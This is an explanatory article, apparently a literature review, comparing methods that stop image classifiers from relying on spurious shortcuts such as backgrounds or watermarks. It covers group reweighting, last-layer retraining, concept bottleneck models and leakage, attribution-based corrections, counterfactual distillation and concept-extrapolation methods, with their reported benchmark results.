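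The length of the first training run matters more. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well. If the first network trains for too long, it memorizes the minority examples and no longer gets them wrong.

Developers have to choose this length and the amount of extra weight. Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on the validation data. When they used average accuracy instead, the final worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The method therefore still needs group labels, but not many. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set (119 photos) and 76.0% with a twentieth.

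### Deep feature reweighting

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) presents deep feature reweighting (DFR), which first trains a network by ERM. It then replaces only the last layer, which computes the answer from a weighted sum of the network's features. DFR trains the new layer on a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group.

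Kirichenko and colleagues balance the data by keeping every validation example from the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others. The standard Waterbirds validation set has 133 photos in each of its two smallest groups, according to *SAGE* (2026), so this gives 532 photos across the four groups. That is few compared with the number of features, so they add a penalty that pushes the new layer's weights on most features to zero. They repeat the step with ten random selections and average the resulting weights.

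The table gives the worst-group accuracy that each method's developers originally reported, with their own result for ERM.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds, ERM → method | CelebA, ERM → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (2019) | Training and tuning | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice (2021) | Tuning | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| DFR (2022) | Last layer and tuning | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |

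All three methods lowered average accuracy somewhat. DFR lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. DFR has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on validation photos that the other two use only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that a developer who has group-labeled data should use it to improve the classifier, not just to choose settings.

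### Evidence that the concept is already encoded

A new last layer can only combine features that the network already computes. If it raises worst-group accuracy from 75% to 93%, those features must contain enough information to tell the birds apart, even though the original classifier often relied on the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by training networks on data with different correlations and then placing the test birds on plain gray.

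| Training photos | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Complete correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained on photos in which each kind of bird always appeared on the same kind of background recognized the birds once the background was removed. Its score for each class was close to the sum of a score for the background and a score for the bird. The shortcut therefore arises largely because the background can add enough to the total to outweigh the bird.

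These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. To check whether the result depended on pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder picture at the bottom. When the two halves were completely correlated, the networks classified the images by the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. But when the bottom picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer trained on balanced data could identify it from the same features with high accuracy.

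It could not reliably recover the bottom picture when that picture was a car or a truck. Shah and colleagues had found that, on this combination, networks relied on the digit alone. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, however, the vehicle was nearly as easy to recover as without the digit. The features may therefore lack the intended concept if the correlation is complete and the shortcut is far simpler.

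Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO works by producing better features. Retraining the last layer changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM and from 90.6% to 90.0% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, none of the specialized training methods they tested beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. Group DRO seems mainly to improve how the last layer weights features that ERM also learns.

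Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they balanced the training of either the last layer or the rest of the network. On datasets dominated by a spurious correlation, balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM, while balancing the rest lowered it by 0.3. On datasets where the main problem was rare kinds of example, balancing the last layer made no difference, while balancing the rest raised it by 1.1 points. ERM's features are therefore not good enough to correct every kind of failure by balancing the last layer alone.

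### How much comes from pretraining

A network can learn much of what it needs for Waterbirds from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took a standard network trained only on ImageNet, gave it a new last layer trained on balanced Waterbirds validation photos, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds as well raised this to 92.9%. A larger network, trained on the version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, scored 94.0% with only its last layer trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% with the rest trained on it too. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in that version, so they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns good features.

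Training on the dataset itself mattered more for CelebA, where the best result was 88.3% without it and 92.2% with it. Networks that started from random weights did much worse than pretrained ones on Waterbirds and satellite images, and somewhat worse on CelebA. Theory also suggests that pretraining matters. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a simple two-layer network trained by ERM can learn the spurious feature quickly while barely learning the intended one. A new last layer on such a network would receive little information about the intended feature.

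Even in a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer may not remove the reliance on a shortcut. In one test on images whose texture and shape suggested different classes, an ImageNet classifier chose the class that matched the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the entire network on those altered images gave 81.4%. In this case, most of the reliance on texture seems to come from earlier layers.

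### Larger comparisons

The original results relied on group labels, at least for tuning. In their comparison of 20 methods, Yang and colleagues also tested the methods without any group labels, using classes in place of groups where a method needed them. Averaged over 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for DFR. On Waterbirds, group DRO fell to 73.1%, because balancing land birds against water birds does not balance the backgrounds.

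DFR still reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 76.3% for a similar method that retrains the last layer with balanced classes. If Yang and colleagues trained DFR's last layer on the validation photos, as the original method does, that would explain much of the difference. Those photos have balanced backgrounds, so they break the correlation between bird type and background even without background labels.

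Later papers don't always test methods under such strict conditions. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every method it compares, including those designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison consistent but overstates how well a developer without group labels could do. Delzer and Bender also found in 2026 that the need for group labels limits many methods in practice.

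### Discovering groups without labels

Recent methods try to find the groups automatically. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's mistakes to do this, as Just Train Twice does, but builds the resulting groups into the classifier. After a first round of training, the method splits each class into an "easy" branch for the examples the network got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. Each branch gets its own output, and the network is trained further to predict both the class and the branch. These steps can be repeated. The network's final answer is the class that contains the highest-scoring branch.

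The table compares the worst-group accuracies that Garg and colleagues report. They ran only their own method on these two datasets and copied the other figures from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
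| GEORGE (groups similar internal representations) | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap (groups similar heatmaps) | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Easy and hard branches | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |

On these benchmarks, the best methods without group labels now come close to those that use them. Results on other datasets are mixed. On a version of Colored MNIST with five classes, the branching method raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 72.9%, compared with 78.5% for group DRO. It made almost no difference on a skin-lesion dataset or on a dataset in which one digit was rare.

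The discovered groups are only approximate. The hard branch for land birds received 82.2% of those on water, and the easy branch received 92.3% of those on land. Land birds on land are so common that the remaining 7.7% would be about 269 training photos, compared with the 151 photos of land birds on water in the hard branch. If most of those 269 also went to the hard branch, it would contain more ordinary examples than exceptions.

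Garg and colleagues give a formula for the share of minority examples among a first network's errors. If the spurious feature matches the label in a proportion ρ of the data, and the network's answer departs from the shortcut in a proportion ε, the share is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives a share of 72%. The actual share in Liu and colleagues' error set was about 46%, so their network did not follow the background as consistently as the formula assumes. The method can also fail when the minority examples are easy to learn and the network makes few mistakes on them.

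### Some examples must break the correlation

The same formula shows why these methods have trouble with very strong correlations. If ρ rises to 0.999 and ε stays at 0.02, only about 5% of the errors are minority examples, and if the correlation is complete, none are. Just Train Twice would then give extra weight to photos that are blurry, mislabeled or hard for some other reason. With a complete correlation, Group DRO fails too, because the two minority groups are empty and a classifier that relies on the background can reduce the loss on both remaining groups to zero.

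DFR is more flexible because it needs balanced data only for the last layer, and the rest of its training data can be completely correlated. But balanced data may be hard to get. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a Waterbirds validation set that keeps the training correlation and therefore has only 13 water birds on land. A balanced selection from it would have 52 photos instead of 532.

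Methods that discover groups can also benefit from tuning on exceptions to the shortcut. Garg and colleagues choose their settings by accuracy on the groups their method finds in the validation data, so they don't need group labels. But on Waterbirds they use the standard validation set, which is balanced and so contains far more exceptions than a developer would normally have.

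## Does it help when people name the concepts or correct the explanations?

Group labels identify which examples are exceptions to the shortcut, but not what the classifier should use instead. People can provide that information more directly by naming the concepts that should determine the answer, such as the shape of a bird's beak, or by examining why a trained classifier gave its answers and correcting the wrong reasons.

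### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the picture, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. They write the classifier as f(g(x)), where g turns the picture x into a score for each concept, such as "black wings: 0.95", and f turns the scores into a label. Every training picture needs concept labels as well as a class label, but new pictures need neither. There are three ways to train the two parts:

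- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, while f learns to predict the label from the true concept values.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- **Joint:** both learn at once by minimizing the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets g distort the concept scores if that helps predict the label.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on CUB, the collection of 11,788 bird photos that was also the source of the birds in Waterbirds. The models had to identify 200 species through 112 yes-or-no concepts. The joint model got 19.9% of test photos wrong and the independent one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

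A person can also change the concept scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact on the film, she can correct that score and the model will update its grade. Grades run from 0 to 3, and giving the model the correct values of just two concepts lowered its typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

Koh and colleagues tested for shortcuts by pasting the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, such as robins against the sky, but the researchers shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test photos wrong, while the joint and independent bottleneck models both got 48.2% wrong.

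The bottleneck helped even though species and background were perfectly correlated. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared in front of many backgrounds, and the background was a poor predictor of that concept. But the bottleneck models still misclassified about twice as many birds as they did on the original photos, and their concept error rate rose from about 3% to 7%. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on which concepts people choose and how the data change. If only water birds had webbed feet, for example, 95% of the webbed feet in the Waterbirds training set would appear on water, and the network could use the background to predict the concept.

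### Deleting a spurious concept

In many concept bottleneck models, f is a weighted sum, so a person can see which concepts count toward each class. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (Kim, Wang and Qiu, 2024) describes a classifier that separates can openers from letter openers. Its two largest weights for "can opener" were on "a small, handheld tool" and "a can". Can openers usually appeared next to cans in the training photos, and the classifier tended to misclassify can openers photographed without a can.

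A person who notices this can delete "a can" from the list before training or set its weight to zero afterward. Setting the weight to zero may also require adjusting the rest of the sum. Suppose a picture needs a score above 1.75 to count as a can opener, a can adds 2, and a round wheel blade adds 1.5. A letter opener beside a can scores 2 and is mistaken for a can opener, while a can opener on its own scores 1.5 and is missed. Setting the can's weight to zero corrects the first mistake, but not the second unless someone also lowers the threshold.

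Kim and colleagues point out that someone with enough expertise still has to choose which weights to remove. Removing them also fails if the other concept scores contain the same information.

### Leakage

Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes-or-no answers. Suppose a network gives "webbed feet" a score of 0.95 for a duck on water and 0.80 for the same duck on land. Both scores count as yes, so the concept prediction is right each time, but f can use the difference to infer the background. When concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves, this is called leakage.

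Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a concept's score contains more information about the label than the concept's true value does. In inter-concept leakage, it contains more information about another concept than the true value does. In terms of mutual information I, with Ĉᵢ for the network's representation of concept i, Cᵢ for its true value and Y for the label, these are

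I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) and I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

Joint training encourages leakage because the extra information lowers the label loss. Leakage is less likely with independent training, because f learns only from true yes-or-no values and so can't learn what small differences in the scores mean.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a spurious feature, the background, leaks into the concept scores on Waterbirds. They used the 112 CUB concepts, which all describe the bird, and trained a separate classifier to predict the background from the concept scores. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

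| Information given to the background classifier | Accuracy on the background |
|---|---|
| Representation of an ordinary network | 90.1% |
| Concept scores from Post-hoc CBM | 72.8% |
| Concept predictions learned from human yes-or-no labels | 53.0% |

Post-hoc CBM doesn't need concept labels, because it scores each concept by using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to compare the picture with the concept's name. Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons for its leakage: CLIP may have learned to associate the features of water birds with the sea, and continuous scores can carry more extra information than yes-or-no values. Their test doesn't separate the two. Either way, a person reading the concept list wouldn't find a background concept to delete. Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.6%, compared with 72.6% for ERM, so a classifier whose explanations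 use sensible concepts can still rely on the shortcut more than one trained with ERM.

Researchers have since developed better ways to measure leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a simple classifier only the concepts that are least related to the label. The classifier should do badly when given the true values of these concepts, so if it does better with the predicted scores, those scores must contain extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a numerical measure for each of the two forms of leakage, with zero meaning no leakage.

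Low task leakage doesn't show that a model's concepts determine its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. Leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. It was only 0.002 for a design called ECBM, because ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tests for this problem by trying to reconstruct a model's predictions from the concept scores it shows to users. For the standard design, there was a gap between the predictions and their reconstructions. The gap widened in a harder version of the test, which suggested more reliance on information outside the concepts. The paper warns that part of the gap may come from training the model's two parts jointly rather than from a separate path around the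 concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because concept lists are rarely complete. With only 22 concepts for CUB, a strict, independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra units, which could store anything, identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost equally well. Its training also penalized wrong answers made when the true concept values replaced the predicted ones. With that penalty, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched the strict model's, about as many as matched between two strict models. Without the penalty, an average of only 2.0 matched.

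This is good evidence that a short concept list lowers accuracy and that extra information doesn't have to displace the named concepts. The extra information could still include shortcuts, because 500 unrestricted units could easily store the background. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the worry about shortcuts legitimate, but considers it a general problem of neural networks and does not try to refute it.

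### Building the concept list with a language model

Labeling concepts by hand is expensive, so Kim and colleagues had language models do most of the work. They used GPT-3 for text and LLaVA, a language model that also accepts pictures. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-3 lists visual features that could distinguish the classes.
2. LLaVA describes every training picture in a sentence, GPT-3 extracts keywords, and the method calculates how strongly each keyword correlates with the label.
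3. The method removes any concept on the list whose meaning is close to that of a strongly correlated keyword.
4. LLaVA answers yes or no for each remaining concept in each training picture.
5. One network learns to predict these answers from the pictures, and a separate classifier learns to predict the label from the concepts.

In MetaShift, one of the three datasets, the training photos show cats on beds or sofas and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test photos show both animals with a shelf. Step 2 flagged the four training objects, as well as words such as "leash" and "frisbee". Step 3 then removed "leash", "a cat bed" and "a cat toy" from the concept list.

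The table shows worst-group accuracy. Label-free CBM is another method that uses CLIP in place of human concept labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Can and letter openers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 62.1% | 68.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 31.6% | 71.4% | 45.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 55.0% | 64.1% | 82.5% |
| Concepts labeled by LLaVA | 83.2% | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| Concepts labeled by people | 85.0% | – | – |
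| Group DRO | 91.4% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

The new method beat ERM on all three datasets, but on Waterbirds it scored about eight points below group DRO. Better concept labels would probably not close that gap, since the method reached only 85.0% even with human labels.

The opener results need caution because the method's average accuracy (86.1%) was lower than its "worst-group" accuracy (90.0%). The 90.0% may be the accuracy on one group that the researchers chose in advance.

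LLaVA was also a poor labeler. On Waterbirds, it found 92% of the features that people had marked as present, but only 21% of its "yes" answers agreed with the human labels. It often confused the background with the object, for instance calling a can opener wooden because it lay on a wooden table. Kim and colleagues had other programs cut out the object before LLaVA answered, which reduced the share of can openers labeled as wooden from 21% to 3%. Correcting this and one other concept raised the reported worst-group accuracy from 80.0% to 90.0%.

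The filter in step 3 also can't tell intended concepts from spurious ones by correlation alone, because both correlate with the label. For the openers, one of the words it flagged was "opener". It can also miss spurious concepts. "A counter", presumably a kitchen counter, remained among the concepts that the classifier associated with can openers. Kim and colleagues chose when to stop training based on worst-group validation accuracy, so the method still used group labels for tuning.

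### Correcting the explanation

Another approach begins with the reasons behind a classifier's answers. A heatmap assigns each pixel an attribution score, which estimates how much that pixel contributed to the answer. Right for the Right Reasons, a method from 2017, asks people to mark the regions that should not matter. It then trains the network to minimize

classification loss + λ · (penalty for large attribution scores in the marked regions).

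In the husky and wolf pictures, a person would mark the snow. This is easy when the spurious feature has its own part of the picture, as snow or a hospital's metal token does. It is much harder when the feature overlaps with the intended concept, because nobody can mark gender separately from the face, or the color of a stain separately from the tissue sample.

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods for such cases. It works on the network's internal activity, where a concept may correspond to a direction, as in the TCAV test. To find the direction for a watermark, the developer takes images of one class and subtracts the average activity for those without the watermark from the average for those with it. The images come from a single class because, if most smiling faces had a watermark and most other faces didn't, the difference across all images would also include smiling.

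The methods use this direction in different ways. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) changes the activity a to

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v,

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activity for images without the feature. If an image measures 5 along the watermark direction and images without a watermark average 1, the method changes the 5 to 1 and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. Augmentative ClArC does the opposite and gives every image the average value for images with the watermark. The later layers then need more training, because otherwise they would assign every image to the class that usually has one.

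Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activity unchanged but trains the network further with a penalty. The penalty is the squared rate at which the class scores change as the activity moves along v, so the network learns to ignore movement in that direction.

All three methods depend on finding the right direction. If the intended concept is not at right angles to v, P-ClArC also removes part of that concept. Repeated deletion similarly damaged the text classifiers that Kumar and colleagues studied.

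### Counterfactual images and a teacher

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) corrects a classifier by adding training images. A generator makes small, realistic changes to an image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the correct answer has also changed.

Suppose a student has learned that a bold watermark means "smiling". Given a photo of someone who isn't smiling, the generator may make the watermark bolder, which changes the student's answer to "smiling". The mouth hasn't changed, so the teacher labels the new image "not smiling". CFKD adds the image to the training data with the teacher's label, which gives the student an example of the rare group of unsmiling people with bold watermarks. If the generator had turned up the corners of the mouth instead, the teacher would also have labeled the image "smiling", and CFKD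 would have discarded it.

CFKD therefore creates the exceptions that ordinary training data lack. It needs no group labels. Delzer and Bender report that it has worked even when the correlation is complete, where the other methods they compared can't be used.

### Nine tests with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR). They used five image tasks:

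- **Squares:** tell dark from bright squares; the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** recognize smiling faces in CelebA; the spurious feature is the boldness of an added watermark.
- **Blond:** recognize blond hair in CelebA; the spurious feature is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** recognize tumor tissue; the spurious feature is which of two hospitals supplied the image.
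- **Follicles:** recognize growing ovarian follicles under a microscope; the spurious feature is their size.

The first four datasets each came in two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of each class, which left two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, it matched in 98% of one class and was evenly split in the other, which left one minority group. Every minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles kept its original 1,507 images and its weaker, natural correlation.

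The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test images when every method except CFKD received the true group labels. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from Delzer and Bender's results.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
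| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
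| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| **Average worst-group accuracy** | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 35.8% |
| **Average of average group accuracy** | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Delzer and Bender rank the methods mainly by average group accuracy, and CFKD scored highest in six of the nine settings. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it scored highest in four settings and averaged only about three points more than RR-ClArC. On the symmetric smiling task, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 51.2%, but the classifier still misclassified nearly half of the worst group.

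On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% and left average group accuracy at 75.4%. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated images, which looked plausible to them, but couldn't find the cause. They note that judging such images takes expertise in tissue samples. A hospital might have the same difficulty, since it would need to tell whether the generator had changed the tumor or only the stain.

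### How fair was the comparison?

CFKD's teacher in these experiments was another network rather than a person. Delzer and Bender had trained it on balanced data for the same task, which gave CFKD information about the intended concept that the other methods didn't have. They could have used those balanced images for DFR instead. The network stands in for a human expert, who would also know the right answers but would have to make about 4,000 judgments for one task, because the generator made four images for each training and validation image.

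DFR, by contrast, had only 32 images in most settings, eight from each group, while its developers used 532 on Waterbirds. Its images also came from the student's own training data, although Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended images that the network had not seen. The student usually classified them all correctly, so there was almost no error to correct. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method and the second-highest average group accuracy.

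Group DRO had a similar problem. Developers normally use it to train a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to the finished student so that all the methods would begin from the same network. The student's training loss was often already close to zero.

Choosing the settings was also unreliable, because with two validation images in a minority group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This probably hurt the ClArC methods most, because Delzer and Bender chose among many versions of each. On Follicles, they picked a version of P-ClArC that had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images, but changing only how it found the direction would have given 81.1%. CFKD avoided this problem by choosing settings by the share of generated images on which the teacher agreed with the student, so the unbiased teacher also helped with tuning.

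Bender also co-developed CFKD and the image generator it used, so this is not an independent test of the method. Delzer and Bender acknowledge DFR's handicap. They tested each setting with a single starting network. Their results are good evidence that an informed teacher helps when exceptions are very scarce, but much weaker evidence that CFKD would beat the other methods if all were given equally good information.

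### Finding the groups automatically

Every method in the comparison except CFKD needs group labels. To see what happens without them, Delzer and Bender tried to create the labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes an attribution map for every image and clusters the images with similar maps. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which reflect a shortcut. For example, photos the network classified by their watermark might form one cluster and those it classified by the mouth another.

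This worked almost perfectly for Squares, but not for more complex features. In four of the nine settings, including both versions of the blond-hair task, Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels. On the symmetric smiling task, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling people with bold watermarks, but only six belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand on a plot after trying many settings. They already knew which spurious feature to look for, which a real developer might not.

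Some clusters reflected other features. In the blond-hair task, SpRAy often grouped the photos by background color instead of gender. In Camelyon17, it singled out images where a black bar covered part of the picture, and the bar appeared in only one class. These features may have been real shortcuts that the researchers hadn't planned, but there were no labels to check this.

Correcting a network with poor group labels can be worse than not correcting it. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. P-ClArC was less sensitive to label quality and still improved on the uncorrected network in all five settings where SpRAy produced usable labels.

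## What can be done when the training data never separate the concept from the shortcut?

In the labeled photos of the HappyFaces dataset, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every other face carries the word SAD. A network trained on these photos could learn to recognize smiles or to read the words, and either rule would label every photo correctly. The photos offer no basis for classifying a smiling face with the word SAD on it. They also don't show which rule is the shortcut, since the smile would be the spurious feature if the developers wanted a program that reads text.

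Reweighting can't solve this problem because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation can create exceptions, but its teacher had to judge thousands of generated images. Other methods search for exceptions in target data, which are pictures from the new setting where people will use the classifier. Developers can often collect these pictures before anyone labels them.

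### Produce the candidates, then ask

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI use "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept correctly from a narrow training situation to a wider one. They propose producing each candidate concept that fits the labeled data and then asking a person which one was meant. For HappyFaces, the candidates would be a smile classifier and a word classifier. The program would find a photo on which they disagree, such as a smiling face marked SAD, and ask for its label. If the person answers "sad", the word classifier is the intended one, and that answer determines the labels of all similar photos.

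Aligned AI released HappyFaces to test the first step. Developers get labeled photos, plus unlabeled ones that include all four combinations of face and word. Their method must return both classifiers and is tested on equal numbers of the four combinations. A network that had learned only to read the words would score 100% on the words and 50% on the smiles, an average of 75%, so only a higher average shows that it has begun to separate the two.

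The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of target data for which the candidate concepts imply different labels. At a mix rate of 10%, only one unlabeled photo in ten shows a smiling face marked SAD or an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. Aligned AI reported that its own method scored 92.5% at that rate.

Even in this simple dataset, more than two rules fit the labels. The labeled photos determine the answer for only two of the four combinations, so a rule could label each of the other two either happy or sad.

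| Photo | Label | Smile rule | Word rule | Happy only if both agree | Happy if either does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | happy | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| Not smiling, SAD | sad | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| Smiling, SAD | none | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | none | sad | happy | sad | happy |

A method that looks for several candidates therefore needs a way to favor the smile and word rules over the last two. It also must counteract simplicity bias, which tends to make independently trained networks learn the same rule. Three methods do this by training classifiers to agree on the labeled data and disagree on the target data, but they require different amounts of disagreement.

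### DivDis: statistical independence

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share all the earlier layers, but each gives its own answer. Training minimizes

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ · Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i; f_j) + λ₂ · Σ_i R(f_i)

- L is a head's classification loss on the labeled data.
- I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data.
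- R measures how far a head's mix of answers on the target data departs from the mix the developer expects. It keeps a head from calling every target photo "happy".

DivDis aims for independence because two heads can disagree on every target photo and still use the same feature. For example, both heads could rely on the word but give opposite answers.

If each head calls half of the target photos happy, two heads that always agree or always disagree share one bit of information, since each head's answer can be worked out from the other's. They share no information only if they agree on exactly half of the photos. The smile and word rules meet this condition when the mix rate is 0.5. At a mix rate of 0.2, they share about 0.28 bits, so DivDis penalizes the correct pair, and the heads can reduce the penalty by getting some photos wrong.

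### D-BAT: maximal disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method called D-BAT. It trains separate networks one after another, because training them together proved unstable. The first network learns by ERM. The second minimizes its classification loss on the labeled data plus α times a penalty for agreeing with the first on the target data. For one photo, the penalty is

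A = −log[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to "happy". The bracket is the probability that the networks would disagree if each drew its answer at random with those probabilities. If both assign 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network switches to 0.1, the bracket rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

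The penalty is lowest when the networks disagree on every target photo. The smile and word rules disagree on every target photo only at a mix rate of 1, when each photo shows either a smiling face marked SAD or an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. At lower mix rates, D-BAT also pushes the second network to classify some smiling faces marked HAPPY as sad. A small α limits this pressure.

Pagliardini and colleagues also acknowledge a risk that the second network will satisfy the penalty without learning anything new about faces. If the target photos are easy to tell from the labeled ones, for instance because they came from a different camera, the network can keep using the old feature and reverse its answers only on the target photos.

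### ACE: confident disagreement on selected photos

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), which trains the heads to disagree only on the photos where they already disagree most. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate instead of accepting a fixed amount of disagreement. Aligned AI has also applied ACE to the game CoinRun.

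Two heads can disagree in two ways: the first answers "happy" and the second "sad", or the reverse. ACE minimizes L_S + L_T, where L_S is the average classification loss on the labeled data, added over the heads, and

L_T = Σ_g (λ_g / k_g) · Σ_{i in T_g} [ ℓ(f₁(xᵢ), c₁ᵍ) + ℓ(f₂(xᵢ), c₂ᵍ) ]

- g is a kind of disagreement, and c₁ᵍ and c₂ᵍ are the answers it assigns to the two heads.
- T_g is the set of k_g target photos most likely to show that kind of disagreement, according to the current heads.
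- ℓ is the loss for one answer, and λ_g sets the weight of each kind of disagreement.

A small change in the network's weights can suddenly move a photo into or out of T_g, so gradient descent can't optimize the selection directly. ACE therefore alternates between two steps:

1. With the network fixed, it calculates how likely each target photo is to show each kind of disagreement, and selects the likeliest.
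2. With the selection fixed, it adjusts the network to lower the total loss.

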